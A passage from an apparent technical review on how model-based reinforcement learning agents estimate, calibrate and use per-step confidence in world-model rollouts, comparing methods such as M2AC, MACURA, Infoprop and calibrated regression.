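Some methods discard doubtful transitions instead of giving them less weight. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) presents M2AC, which simulates many rollouts in parallel. At every step, it keeps a fixed share of the new transitions for training, choosing the least uncertain. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty from the reward of each transition it keeps. In one version, a rollout ends when M2AC discards one of its transitions. If the share is one half, 50 of 100 rollouts remain after one step, 25 after two and 12 after three. In the other version, all the rollouts continue, and discarding a transition does not affect later ones.

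The method rests on a bound for an idealized rollout that switches from the model to the real environment at the first discarded transition. The value of this rollout can exceed the policy's real value by at most

2r_max/(1 − γ) × ε × Σ γᵗp(t).

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε is the model's largest error on any transition it keeps, and p(t) is the probability that the rollout still uses the model at step t. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, a ten-step rollout that uses the model throughout can overestimate the value by up to about 19 points. If half the remaining rollouts stop using the model at each step, the limit falls to about 4 points. Pan and colleagues cannot measure ε reliably, so they control the share of transitions that M2AC keeps.

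A fixed share has an obvious weakness. M2AC keeps half of the transitions even if all of them are bad, and discards half even if all of them are good. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replace the ranking with a threshold. Their method, MACURA, continues a rollout only while the ensemble's disagreement u stays below

κ = ξ × (average 95th percentile of u at the first simulated step).

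All rollouts start from states the agent has visited, so the first step shows how much the models disagree in familiar situations. The constant ξ makes the threshold stricter or looser. A rollout also ends after ten steps, because errors can build up even if every step stays below the threshold.

MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most of the simulated robots. Part of this advantage came from exploration, because only MACURA added random noise to the agent's real actions in the main comparison. Without the noise, it did substantially worse on the humanoid. In a more direct test of the stopping rules, replacing MACURA's threshold with M2AC's ranking and changing nothing else also reduced performance substantially.

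Learning on the humanoid became unstable when the threshold ξ was too loose (high) or too strict (low). Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability at high ξ to model exploitation. At low ξ, they suspect that the remaining simulated data was too narrow and that the critic overfitted to it.

Infoprop, a later method from the same research group, also limits the total doubt along a rollout. At each step, Frauenknecht and colleagues calculate the information loss h, which measures in bits how uncertain the real next state remains once the model has made its prediction. It is zero when the models in the ensemble agree perfectly. A rollout stops at step t if

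hₜ > λ₁ or h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ > λ₂.

The single-step limit λ₁ is the 99th percentile of h on real data, and the total limit λ₂ is 100 times the 1st percentile. If these percentiles are 0.5 and 0.02 bits, the total limit is 2 bits. A rollout can then have 100 steps as reliable as the model's best predictions, or four steps at the single-step limit.

If a step that loses h bits of information has a confidence of 2⁻ʰ, adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the confidences, and a total loss of 2 bits corresponds to a carried confidence of 0.25. The second limit therefore works like a hard threshold on carried confidence. Infoprop also applies both limits to each state variable separately, so high uncertainty about one variable stops the rollout even if the others are certain, whereas LucidWM's average could hide that uncertainty.

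Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, and its simulated data for the hopping robot stayed closer to the real data than MACURA's did. The agent performed at least as well as MACURA's on several robots. But better simulated data did not guarantee a better policy. Learning was unstable on the humanoid, and the researchers think the main cause was again a critic that fitted its training data too closely.

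### Is the uncertainty doing the work?

Uncertainty can also set the length of the rollouts used to train the world model. Training on multi-step rollouts teaches the model to work with its own predictions, but long rollouts are of little use while the model is still poor. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) tested a way to adjust the length automatically. They trained a model of a four-legged robot on batches of recorded movements. Each rollout lasted between 4 and 32 steps and stopped when the average disagreement among five prediction networks reached a threshold.

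This model needed 72% less rollout computation to reach the same accuracy as a model that always trained on 32 steps. At the end of training, its error over 160 steps was also lower, 0.389 against 0.429. But a model that always trained on 8 steps saved almost as much computation, 66%, and was slightly more accurate over the first 32 steps. It was less accurate in long simulations, with an error of 0.458 after 160 steps.

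Zymla and colleagues then ran a control to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of rollout length. They recorded rollout lengths throughout training, then trained new models with the same sequence of lengths but without using uncertainty to stop rollouts. These models were just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them as the model improved. The uncertainty estimate helped by finding a good schedule automatically, but recognizing particular doubtful steps brought no measurable gain. One possible reason is that the rule stops a whole batch at once, so it cannot stop an unreliable rollout while continuing a reliable one in the same batch.

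Zymla and colleagues found no clear difference between the adaptive and fixed-horizon models when they used them to train policies. A reward penalty for uncertainty had a clearer effect. Without it, policies earned high returns in the world model but lower returns in the robot simulator that stood in for reality. A stronger penalty narrowed this gap but also lowered returns in the world model.

### Stopping a rollout is not the same as marking down a plan

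When a rollout stops, the agent needs an estimate of the return that would have followed. MACURA and Infoprop get this estimate from the critic. In the earlier example with plans A and B, a threshold of 0.3 would stop plan B's rollout before its doubtful third transition. If the critic expects a return of 8 from the last simulated state, plan B keeps its full score and is chosen over plan A. MOReL also stops at doubtful transitions, but it pessimistically assigns the lowest possible return to everything after them.

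Pessimism matters less for an agent that can collect new data. If it overrates an action, it will probably try that action and learn from the result, which is acceptable if the mistake is not too harmful. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues argue that a reward penalty like M2AC's can slow learning in this setting, because it discourages the agent from visiting the states where new data would most improve its model. An offline agent cannot correct its mistakes this way, which helps explain why CBOP's estimates diverged without a margin.

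The table compares these methods with LucidWM's planning score. The fallback is what the agent relies on in place of the simulated steps that a method down-weights or cuts off as doubtful.

| Method | What the doubt changes | Does doubt accumulate along the rollout? | Fallback | Can doubt change the preferred plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidWM, when planning | Weight of every later reward | Yes, as a product | Zero | Yes, against doubtful plans if rewards are positive |
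| STEVE | Weight of each rollout length | Indirectly, through the spread of whole rollouts | Critic | Yes, if the critic and the simulation disagree |
| CBOP | Weight of each rollout length, and a margin | Indirectly, through the spread of whole rollouts | Critic, minus the margin | Yes, against doubtful plans |
| ELVIS | Weight of the rest of the rollout | Yes, as a product | Average of the critics | Yes, if the critics and the simulation disagree |
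| MEEE and WIMLE | Influence of one transition on training | No | Other training data | Only by giving real data more influence |
| LOGO | How often the agent trains on a transition | No | Other training data | Only by changing the mix of training data |
| M2AC | Whether the agent trains on a transition | Only in the version that ends rollouts | Critic | Yes, through the reward penalty |
| MACURA | Whether the rollout continues | No, but rollouts end after ten steps | Critic | Only by changing the training data |
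| Infoprop | Whether the rollout continues | Yes, as a sum | Critic | Only by changing the training data |
| Adaptive truncation | Length of the rollouts that train the world model | No, the rule uses only the current step | None | Only through the world model, with no clear effect in tests |

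## How well calibrated must the step confidence be?

Most of the methods in the previous section only have to distinguish better simulated transitions from worse ones. A planner that multiplies rewards by the product of its step confidences also depends on the confidence values themselves, because the size of the product decides whether a large doubtful reward beats a small safe one. Confidences are calibrated when they match how often predictions are right. To check this, a designer first has to define what counts as right.

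### What a confidence of 0.9 refers to

In the survival reading described earlier, the step confidence is the probability that a rollout that has matched reality so far, to within some tolerance, will still match after the next transition. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the step confidences is the probability that the whole rollout matches. If the carried confidence is 0.47, about 47 of 100 such rollouts should match reality, which anyone can test by executing the plans and counting the matches.

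*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a video world model to output probabilities of this sort. For each small part of a generated video's latent code, a network predicts the probability that the error is at most ε. It is trained with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the error was within ε and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the average loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. The prediction depends on ε, so a confidence of 0.9 means little without its tolerance. For a planner, a sensible tolerance is the largest error that still lets the rest of the plan work, perhaps a few millimetres for a grasp and half a metre for a walk across a room.

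Each of these confidences describes a frame rather than a transition. It compares a generated frame with the real frame that followed the same actions, so it is a kind of carried confidence that already includes the error built up since the start. Multiplying these confidences along the rollout would count early errors again at every later step. If the true carried confidence falls by 2% per step, it is 0.82 after ten steps, but the product of the ten frame confidences would be 0.33.

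Random environments need a more careful definition, because even a perfect model's simulation often differs from what happens. A model that correctly gives a traffic light a 50% chance of being red will simulate the wrong colour half the time. One solution is to compare distributions instead of single outcomes. *CaliBench* (2026) does this for six leading video models, with 32 generated videos for each of nine scenes, and finds that the models concentrate on a few outcomes instead of reproducing the reference distribution. In the roulette scene, several models often left the ball in an ambiguous place, so there was no outcome to score. The other solution, from Frauenknecht and colleagues, is to ask how certain the matching real trajectory would be if the environment's random disturbances were the same as in the simulation, so that only the model's own error counts.

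LucidWM's confidence has a different meaning, because its doubt is the share of a prediction that no experience supports. Suppose an agent has tried an action 18 times and always got the same result. With a prior weight of 2, the doubt is 0.1. If the environment is deterministic, the prediction is always right, yet multiplying 0.9 over ten such steps gives 0.35 (before LucidWM's small rescaling). Wen and colleagues justify the product by comparing a rollout to a chain of advisers, each vouching for the next, and subjective logic does multiply trust along such a chain. But this comparison assumes that each confidence is the probability that a step is reliable, which the evidence formula does not guarantee.

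A step's confidence can also be a score that is not a probability. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the spread of its model's predictions tracks the final error well, and that the relationship is linear on log-log axes above about one pixel. The spread is useful for comparing predictions, but it is a distance, so multiplying the spreads from several steps does not give a probability.

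### Small errors multiply

Small differences in step confidence compound over a long plan. After 30 steps, a confidence of 0.99 per step gives a product of 0.74, while 0.95 gives 0.21. If every stated confidence is too high by a factor of 1 + δ, the carried confidence after H steps is too high by a factor of (1 + δ)ᴴ. Keeping it within 10% of the right value over 30 steps requires an average error per step below about 0.3%.

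A consistent error in the step confidences distorts their product far more than random errors do. If every confidence is 1% too high, the product is 35% too high after 30 steps. If each is off by about 1% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the product is typically off by 5% or 6%.

An error that affects every transition equally may not change the agent's choice. It acts like a slightly different discount factor, so the planner gives later rewards too much or too little weight. Two plans that each collect a single reward at the same step keep their order. When rewards are spread over several steps, the order can change, because the error affects later rewards more than earlier ones. Errors that affect one plan more than another are more harmful, for example when the confidences are right in familiar states and too high in unfamiliar ones.

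### Ranking and scale

Step confidences can rank every transition correctly and still lead to the wrong plan. In the two-plan example, plan A was well supported and scored 4.80, while plan B depended on one transition with a confidence of 0.5 and scored 3.80. Raising every confidence to the power 0.25 keeps the transitions in the same order but changes 0.98 to 0.995 and 0.5 to 0.84. Plan A then scores 4.95 and plan B 6.64, so the planner again chooses the doubtful plan. B scores higher than A whenever the exponent is below about 0.67.

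Many common tests can't detect this distortion. AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on order. Dropping the fifth of simulated steps with the lowest carried confidence also removes the same steps as before, because raising every factor to a power raises the product to the same power. Wen and colleagues' main tests are mostly of these kinds, so they support LucidWM's ranking much better than its scale.

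One of their results suggests that the scale of the doubt may be wrong. They derive that a given prediction's expected squared error is proportional to u/(2 + u), assuming the evidence is what it appears to be. Halving a small doubt roughly halves this factor, but on the cheetah robot the measured error fell about 25-fold while the doubt halved. This shows that the doubt is a poor guide to the size of the visible error. It does not refute the formula, because the measured error was in pixels and the formula concerns probabilities in the latent code.

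Some evidence suggests that the scale of uncertainty estimates affects decisions. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that repeatedly chooses the option with the highest plausible reward. They point out that its uncertainty estimates must be of the same order of magnitude for it to compare options. Correcting the scale raised its total reward from 208 to 604 on one real data set and from 558 to 678 on another, where the best possible total was 1,200. The correction made no real difference on two artificial data sets. This agent seeks out uncertainty instead of avoiding it, but it must also weigh uncertainty against reward.

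Step confidence must also distinguish more reliable transitions from less reliable ones. Suppose half of all transitions are 99% reliable and half are 91% reliable, and the model gives them all a confidence of 0.95. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but all plans of the same length get the same carried confidence. Malik and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1 wherever the data allow it. They prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy, but that value is an average over all the states the policy visits. A planner compares plans from a single state, where errors that cancel in that average may remain.

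All three versions of Mei and colleagues' network had low calibration error, but in the two versions where they could compare confidence with error directly, the correlations were only −0.37 and −0.17. A planner using such a network would get roughly calibrated confidences, but they would be a weak basis for preferring one prediction to another.

### When errors share a cause

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone knocked a robot's camera out of line overnight. If the camera moved, all 20 steps of a simulated plan are wrong, and otherwise all of them are right. Each step is right with probability 0.9, so a designer who calibrates the steps one at a time will set every confidence to 0.9. Multiplying those confidences gives 0.12, but the probability that all 20 steps are right is 0.9.

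The chain rule works here if each step's confidence is the probability that the step is right *given that the earlier ones were*. If the first step is right, the camera is straight and the other 19 steps are certain to be right. The correct confidences are therefore 0.9 for the first step and 1 for the rest.

Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose a robot doesn't know how slippery the floor is, and this adds the same unknown error to its position at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After 20 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be only 4.5 cm. The chance of ending within 10 cm of the predicted position is 38% with the shared error, but 97% if the errors are assumed independent. A shared cause therefore makes the product too low when it makes all the steps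 succeed or fail together, and too high when it pushes many small errors in the same direction.

*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, by Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, describes the second problem in PILCO, an earlier planning method. PILCO ignores the connection between model errors at successive steps and so underestimates how uncertain later states are. Their version draws one plausible model at random and keeps it for the whole rollout. When swinging up a pendulum attached to a cart, its final cost was 25% lower than PILCO's, although they also replaced PILCO's type of model with a neural network.

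An ensemble offers the same choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* describes one scheme that picks a new ensemble member at every step and another that keeps the same member throughout, because the laws of the real environment do not change between steps. Liu and Liu also keep one sampled model per rollout. With this approach, a planner could estimate carried confidence as the share of models whose rollouts still reach the planned state, without multiplying anything. If one model in ten diverges at the first step and the others agree to the end, the share is 0.9 at every step. This method accounts for shared causes that the models disagree about, but not for errors that they all make.

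### Dividing time more finely

A minimum doubt per step compounds, so the carried confidence depends on the number of steps, even when the plan and the robot are the same. With a minimum of 0.01, the doubt alone lowers the carried confidence to 0.90 if the designer simulates one second in 10 steps, and to 0.37 if the designer uses 100 steps.

The ordinary discount factor has the same problem. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) notes that a discount factor γ gives a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so shorter steps also shorten the horizon in seconds. Its remedy is to bring γ closer to 1 as the steps get shorter. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual correction, which raises γ to the power of the step length and multiplies rewards by the step length. The same rule works for confidence:

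new step confidence = (old step confidence)^(new step length / old step length).

When steps become ten times shorter, a per-step confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.999, and the carried confidence after one second is again 0.90. Wen and colleagues' rescaling removes the effect of the minimum doubt, but doubt above the minimum still compounds. With a doubt of 0.02 per step, the rescaled carried confidence falls to 0.36 after 100 steps.

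The rule assumes that doubt builds up steadily over time. If the doubt comes from one event, such as a grasp, it should be divided among only the steps that simulate that event. Count-based doubt partly adjusts for the recording rate, because an agent that records ten times as often collects ten times as many transitions. But successive recordings are nearly identical, so treating them as independent evidence would make the agent overconfident.

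Another option is to take fewer steps. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) describes a model that takes the step length as an input and is trained on many lengths. It can predict 30 milliseconds ahead in one step, where a model with a fixed step would need 12 to 20 steps. With a doubt of 0.01 per step, the carried confidence would be 0.99 after the single step and between 0.82 and 0.89 after the 12 to 20 shorter steps. A designer using such a model has to measure the doubt separately for each step length, because one long prediction may be less reliable than one short one.

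### When lower confidence gives a better estimate

Even a well-calibrated confidence can make the estimated return worse, because whatever the planner uses in place of the simulation may be less accurate. If it uses the critic's estimate, Wen and colleagues' condition from earlier applies, so the model's later one-step errors must average more than (1 − γ) times the critic's largest error.

A single step shows why. Let Δ be the critic's largest error, and let δ be the error that one more simulated step adds, both in units of return. If the agent stops simulating and uses the critic now, the error is at most Δ. If it simulates one more step first, the error is at most δ + γΔ. Stopping is better when δ is greater than (1 − γ)Δ.

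In an example four-step rollout with γ = 0.95, the second transition leads somewhere the model predicts badly. The model's errors at the four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The table shows the bound on the total error for different confidences in the second transition, with every other confidence set to 1 and no other weighting of the steps.

| Critic's largest error | Model error needed to justify a discount | Bound at confidence 1 | Bound at confidence 0.5 | Bound at confidence 0 |
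|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 8.29 | 7.85 | 7.42 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 18.07 | 18.16 | 18.25 |

Discounting the second transition helps with the better critic but does harm with the worse one, because even a poor simulation is better than that critic. The bound is linear in the confidence, so its lowest value is always at 0 or 1. It therefore supports a rule for when to stop simulating, but confidences in between need a different justification, such as their meaning as probabilities.

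The condition is much stricter when the planning score uses zero as its fallback value, because the fallback's error is then the whole remaining return. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, this error can be as large as r_max/(1 − γ), and multiplying it by (1 − γ) gives r_max. Without a critic at the end, the discount therefore tightens the bound only where one simulated step throws off the estimate of future return by more than r_max, the largest possible reward. A missed grasp can easily do that, but ordinary drift usually won't. The discount may still be useful as a precaution, but it then makes the estimates less accurate.

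Liu and Liu study the same trade-off for a planner that simulates k steps and then uses the critic. If the search for the best plan is perfect, their bound on the loss in return is

2/(1 − γᵏ) × [ε_f(R_max·Σ tγᵗ + kγᵏV_max) + γᵏε_v], with the sum running from t = 0 to k − 1.

Here ε_f is an upper bound on the model's uncertainty in every state, ε_v is the critic's largest error, and R_max and V_max are the largest reward and the largest value the critic can give. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1, V_max = 5, ε_f = 0.01 and ε_v = 1, the bound is 39.9 for one simulated step, 9.3 for five, 6.1 for ten, 5.4 for twenty and 6.1 for forty. The bound falls at first because simulating more steps reduces the critic's share of the error, but it eventually rises as the model's share grows.

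This trade-off depends on V_max being low. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, returns could be as high as 20. If V_max is set to 20, the model's part of the bound is 7.6 for every k, and the longest simulation always has the lowest bound. Liu and Liu also write that only the critic's error affects a planner with k = 1, but their formula still contains a model term in that case. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020), which has an earlier bound of the same form, uses a separate formula for the one-step case that contains only the critic's error.

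In practice, Liu and Liu chose k by trying several values. On the three tasks they show, the chosen k did better than planning either one step ahead or ten times as far. Their bound uses one error limit for all states, so it can only set the same horizon for all of them. Wen and colleagues' condition can distinguish a rollout that stays in familiar states from one that leaves them, but a planner would need to know the model's later errors to apply it.

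### Requirements and tests

The requirements below are listed from most to least important for a planner that multiplies confidences. Ranking comes first because rescaling cannot fix a measure that assigns high confidence to the wrong transitions.

1. **Doubtful transitions rank below reliable ones.** Compare simulated steps at the same depth, as Wen and colleagues did, and check that those with the lowest confidence have the largest errors. The sample should include plans that the planner chose, because a planner that favours high scores also favours plans whose confidence is too high.
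2. **Carried confidence has the right scale.** Group rollouts by carried confidence, execute the plans, and compare each group's stated confidence with the share that stayed within tolerance. For 30-step rollouts with a true carried confidence of 0.55, about 83 executions give a standard error of 10% of that value.
3. **The confidences allow for shared causes.** Measure how often each step is right on its own, multiply these frequencies, and compare the product with how often whole rollouts are right. A higher rate for whole rollouts means that failures tend to occur together. A lower rate suggests that small errors are adding up.
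4. **The fallback value is better than the simulation it replaces.** On recorded trajectories that the model has not trained on, compare the error of the simulated return with the error of the fallback value from the same state. Where the simulation is more accurate, the discount makes the estimate worse.
5. **Step length does not change the result.** Simulate the same few seconds with steps of two different lengths. If the predictions are equally accurate, the carried confidence at the end should be the same. This matters only to designers who change the step length or compare plans that use different ones.

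## Where do the confidence estimates come from, and how good are they?

A planner can't compare a simulated transition with the real outcome before it acts, so it has to estimate each transition's uncertainty from something it can compute in advance, such as the spread of the model's predictions, the distance from the training data, or a record of past errors. These signals respond to different kinds of uncertainty, so one estimator can rate a transition's uncertainty as high while another rates it as low.

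### What each estimator measures

The uncertainty estimate that needs the least computation is the spread of the world model's own prediction. Many world models output a probability distribution over next states, and calculating its variance or entropy takes almost no extra computation. Some systems measure the spread by sampling. AHEAD, a robot-arm system described in *Intercepting the Future* (2026), draws several simulated futures from one model. It stops a rollout when their variance exceeds the 90th percentile of the variances on its training data, or after ten steps.

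The predicted spread mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. It can miss epistemic uncertainty, because a network may output a narrow distribution for a situation unlike anything in its training data. It sometimes reflects model inadequacy, because training can widen the spread to cover patterns the model cannot fit, as if they were noise.

Ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty more directly. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train K small networks alongside one world model. Each network fₖ predicts the code of the next camera image from the current state and action, and the doubt is the variance of their predictions around the average prediction f̄:

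u = Σ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² / (K − 1).

A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average outcome. With enough data, all K networks learn the same average, so their disagreement disappears even if the outcome is random. They can also converge on the same wrong prediction if they share a limitation.

A designer can also add the two quantities. If every model outputs a mean and a variance, the ensemble's total variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. The table compares two transitions, each with an outcome of 0 or 1, for an ensemble of five models.

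| Transition | Average predicted variance | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip that the models know well | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| An unfamiliar step, for which the models predict 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 with certainty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The first prediction is as good as possible and the second is little better than a guess, but their totals are almost the same. Ranking them by a single model's predicted variance puts them in the wrong order.

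A third approach measures how far a state and action lie from the training data. This detects unfamiliar inputs, but a model may predict some of those well. For example, a model that has learned how objects fall may be accurate for a drop twice as high as any in its data. Distance also does not detect errors in familiar situations, and it depends on which features the designer uses to measure it.

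Evidence-based heads, such as the one in LucidWM, make a prediction and estimate how much experience supports it at the same time. A fifth approach is to train a network to predict the model's errors. Mei and colleagues chose this for video models because these often have billions of parameters, so training an ensemble or repeating every prediction many times would take too much computation.

| Estimator | Extra cost | Responds to randomness? | Detects a lack of data? | Detects an inadequate model? |
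|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance or entropy | Almost none, or several samples | Yes | Unreliably | Sometimes, as apparent noise |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks | Little, given enough data | Yes | Usually not |
| Distance from training data | Stored data or a fitted region | No | Yes, with false alarms | No |
| Evidence-based head | Almost none | Partly | Yes | Usually not |
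| Trained error predictor | One network and a record of errors | Yes | Only if it generalizes to new situations | Yes, in familiar situations |

### Random but well-understood steps

Discounting by the wrong kind of uncertainty can make a planner reject the better plan. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route passes a traffic light that is red half the time. The robot earns 10 if the light is green and 8 if it is red, so the route is worth 9 on average. A detour without a light is worth 7. The world model has all these numbers exactly right.

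If the designer uses entropy as the doubt and scales it from 0 to 1, an even split between two outcomes has a doubt of 1. The step confidence at the light is then 0, so the usual route scores 0 and the robot takes the detour. A milder scale may not help, because the detour scores higher whenever the doubt at the light is above 22%. Ensemble disagreement would be close to zero, so the usual route would keep its score of 9.

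Randomness matters if the planner simulates only one future per plan, because a plan may then score well by luck. Simulating more futures and averaging their scores fixes this, but a confidence discount does not. If the agent should avoid risk, its designer can state this in the objective, since a confidence discount doesn't express risk aversion either.

### Which estimates follow the real error?

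Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several measures of uncertainty with the true prediction error. They trained ensembles on recorded data from simulated robots, then tested them on data that other policies had collected from the same robot and on policies that exploited the model. To find policies that exploited the model, they trained policies in it without a penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each simulated transition in the real environment and measured the error.

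The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the error. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the transitions exactly by their error, and 0 means that it does not help rank them.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
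| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three measures perform similarly, and the other two are much weaker. Lu and colleagues suggest that M2AC's measure fails here because its designers intended it for agents that start with far less data. On HalfCheetah, even the best measures were clearly worse on the exploiting policies. This matters for planning because a planner also searches for plans that the model overestimates.

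MOPO's predicted variance probably does so well because these simulated robots have no randomness, so any spread in the predictions must come from the model's own errors or limits. In a random environment, both this measure and the ensemble's total standard deviation would also penalize well-understood randomness. The comparison therefore supports these measures only for deterministic tasks.

A measure that ranked predictions well by their error did not always match the size of that error. On HalfCheetah's exploiting policies, MOPO's measure had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the error but an ordinary correlation of only 0.42, partly because many of its values bunch together at the extremes. A planner that multiplies confidences would be sensitive to this distortion. Lu and colleagues also found that the successful measures tracked prediction error more closely than they tracked distance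 from the training data, and could correctly give low uncertainty to inputs far from any of that data.

### Bounds instead of probabilities

All these measures start from predictions of the next state, but planning requires an estimate of how far the return might be wrong. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why the difference matters with a small task called Go-Right. An agent walks ten steps down a hallway and receives a reward of -1 for each step to the right. If it arrives when a status light reaches full brightness, it wins a prize, two prize lights turn on, and each further move to the right gives a reward of 3.

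Go-Right is deterministic, but its status light follows a pattern that depends on the light's last two values. The world model receives only the current value, and the light's changes appear random given that input. More data would not help, because the problem is model inadequacy.

The first measure they tested adds up the predicted variances of all the state variables along a rollout. The status light rarely affects the return, but it is unpredictable at every step, so the total is nearly always high. The agent hardly used its model and learned no faster than it would have without one.

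Measuring the spread of simulated returns avoids this problem, because noise that doesn't affect the return cancels out. This worked well with 40 sampled rollouts per decision. Talvitie and colleagues then changed only the number of prize lights, from two to ten. The model gives each light an independent one-in-three chance of turning on, so its predicted probability of a win is now close to zero. The figures below are for one arrival at the prize.

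| | Two prize lights | Ten prize lights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of winning | 11% | 0.0017% |
| Variance, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 | 0.099 | 0.000017 |
| Chance that 40 samples include a win | 99% | 0.07% |
| Lowest and highest possible outcome | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The model is even more wrong with ten lights, yet the variance falls by a factor of almost 6,000. The variance depends on the model's probabilities, which are the part that is wrong. The gap between the best and worst possible outcomes stays the same because it depends only on which outcomes the model gives a nonzero probability. Sampling will miss that gap if no sample includes a win.

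Bounding-box inference calculates uncertainty without sampling. It stores a lowest and a highest value for every state variable. At each step, the model takes this box of states as input and returns bounds on the next state and the reward. These bounds give a lowest and a highest return, and the difference between them is the uncertainty. The agent then gives less weight to learning targets with a wide range, much as STEVE does for targets with high variance.

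With ten prize lights, the hand-written version of the bounding-box method performed as well as before, while the sampling methods did worse than learning without a model. Bounding boxes also gave the best results when the agent learned its model as a set of decision trees. They were less useful with neural networks, because each layer widens the bounds from the previous one. The method assumes that every variable can reach its extreme at the same time, so it tends to overestimate uncertainty.

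Results were less clear on Acrobot, a task where a two-jointed arm has to swing upwards. With decision trees, the agent learned fastest when it used the simple sum of predicted variances, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why. That advantage shrank when they added an irrelevant random variable to the state. Bounding boxes never caused a serious failure in the experiments, but bounds learned from too little data could still be too narrow. The researchers leave epistemic uncertainty to future work.

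### Correcting the scale on held-out data

If an estimator ranks transitions well by uncertainty but its estimates are on the wrong scale, a designer can correct them afterwards. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives a simple algorithm for doing this with models that predict a probability distribution for a number, such as a joint's next position.

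1. Set aside some transitions that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, find the share of the predicted probability that lies below the true value. If the model put 30% of the probability below it, record 0.3.
3. For each level p between 0 and 1, count the share of recorded numbers that are at most p. If the model is calibrated, this share is close to p.
4. Fit a curve R that gives the observed share for each p. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.
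5. From then on, replace each predicted probability F(y) that the value is at most y with R(F(y)).

Suppose that only 80 of 100 true values fall below the model's 95% level. The curve then corrects 95% to 80%.

A planner can calculate a step's confidence from the corrected distribution. Suppose the model predicts a cube's position with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the rest of the plan works if the error is at most 3 mm. For a bell curve, the cumulative probabilities at the two limits are 6.7% and 93.3%, so the uncorrected confidence is 0.87. If observed outcomes fell below those levels 15% and 85% of the time, the corrected confidence is 0.70. Over ten such steps, the correction lowers the product of the confidences from 0.24 to 0.03.

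Kuleshov and colleagues tested the correction on eight standard data sets. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. The correction reduced the average error from 0.12 to 0.03 for a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty. Uncorrected ensembles averaged 0.13. With a simpler linear model, the correction made calibration slightly worse on two of the eight data sets.

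Malik and colleagues applied this correction to planning in 2019. After every trial, their agent refitted the curve on held-out transitions and used the corrected model to plan. On HalfCheetah, it came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, while the leading method at the time needed twice as many.

In their other planning test, an agent ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. It lost one point for each item that spoiled and one for each item that a customer wanted but could not buy. The original model had led the agent to order too little. With the correction, spoilage rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of the units shipped, but unmet demand fell from 5.4% to 2.8%. The total loss fell by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793 (the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%).

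These gains came from more accurate predictions of the return, not from a confidence discount. Malik and colleagues also note that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, a 2021 follow-up to the recalibration method, cites their results as evidence that calibration improves decisions.

The algorithm applies the same curve to every prediction, which limits its usefulness for carried confidence. If all the predictions are bell curves, it stretches every interval by the same factor, so it cannot change which transitions look most doubtful. Suppose the model's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time in familiar states and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and that 5% of the held-out transitions are unfamiliar. The overall rate is 87%, so the curve barely changes the intervals,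 which remain far too narrow in the unfamiliar states.

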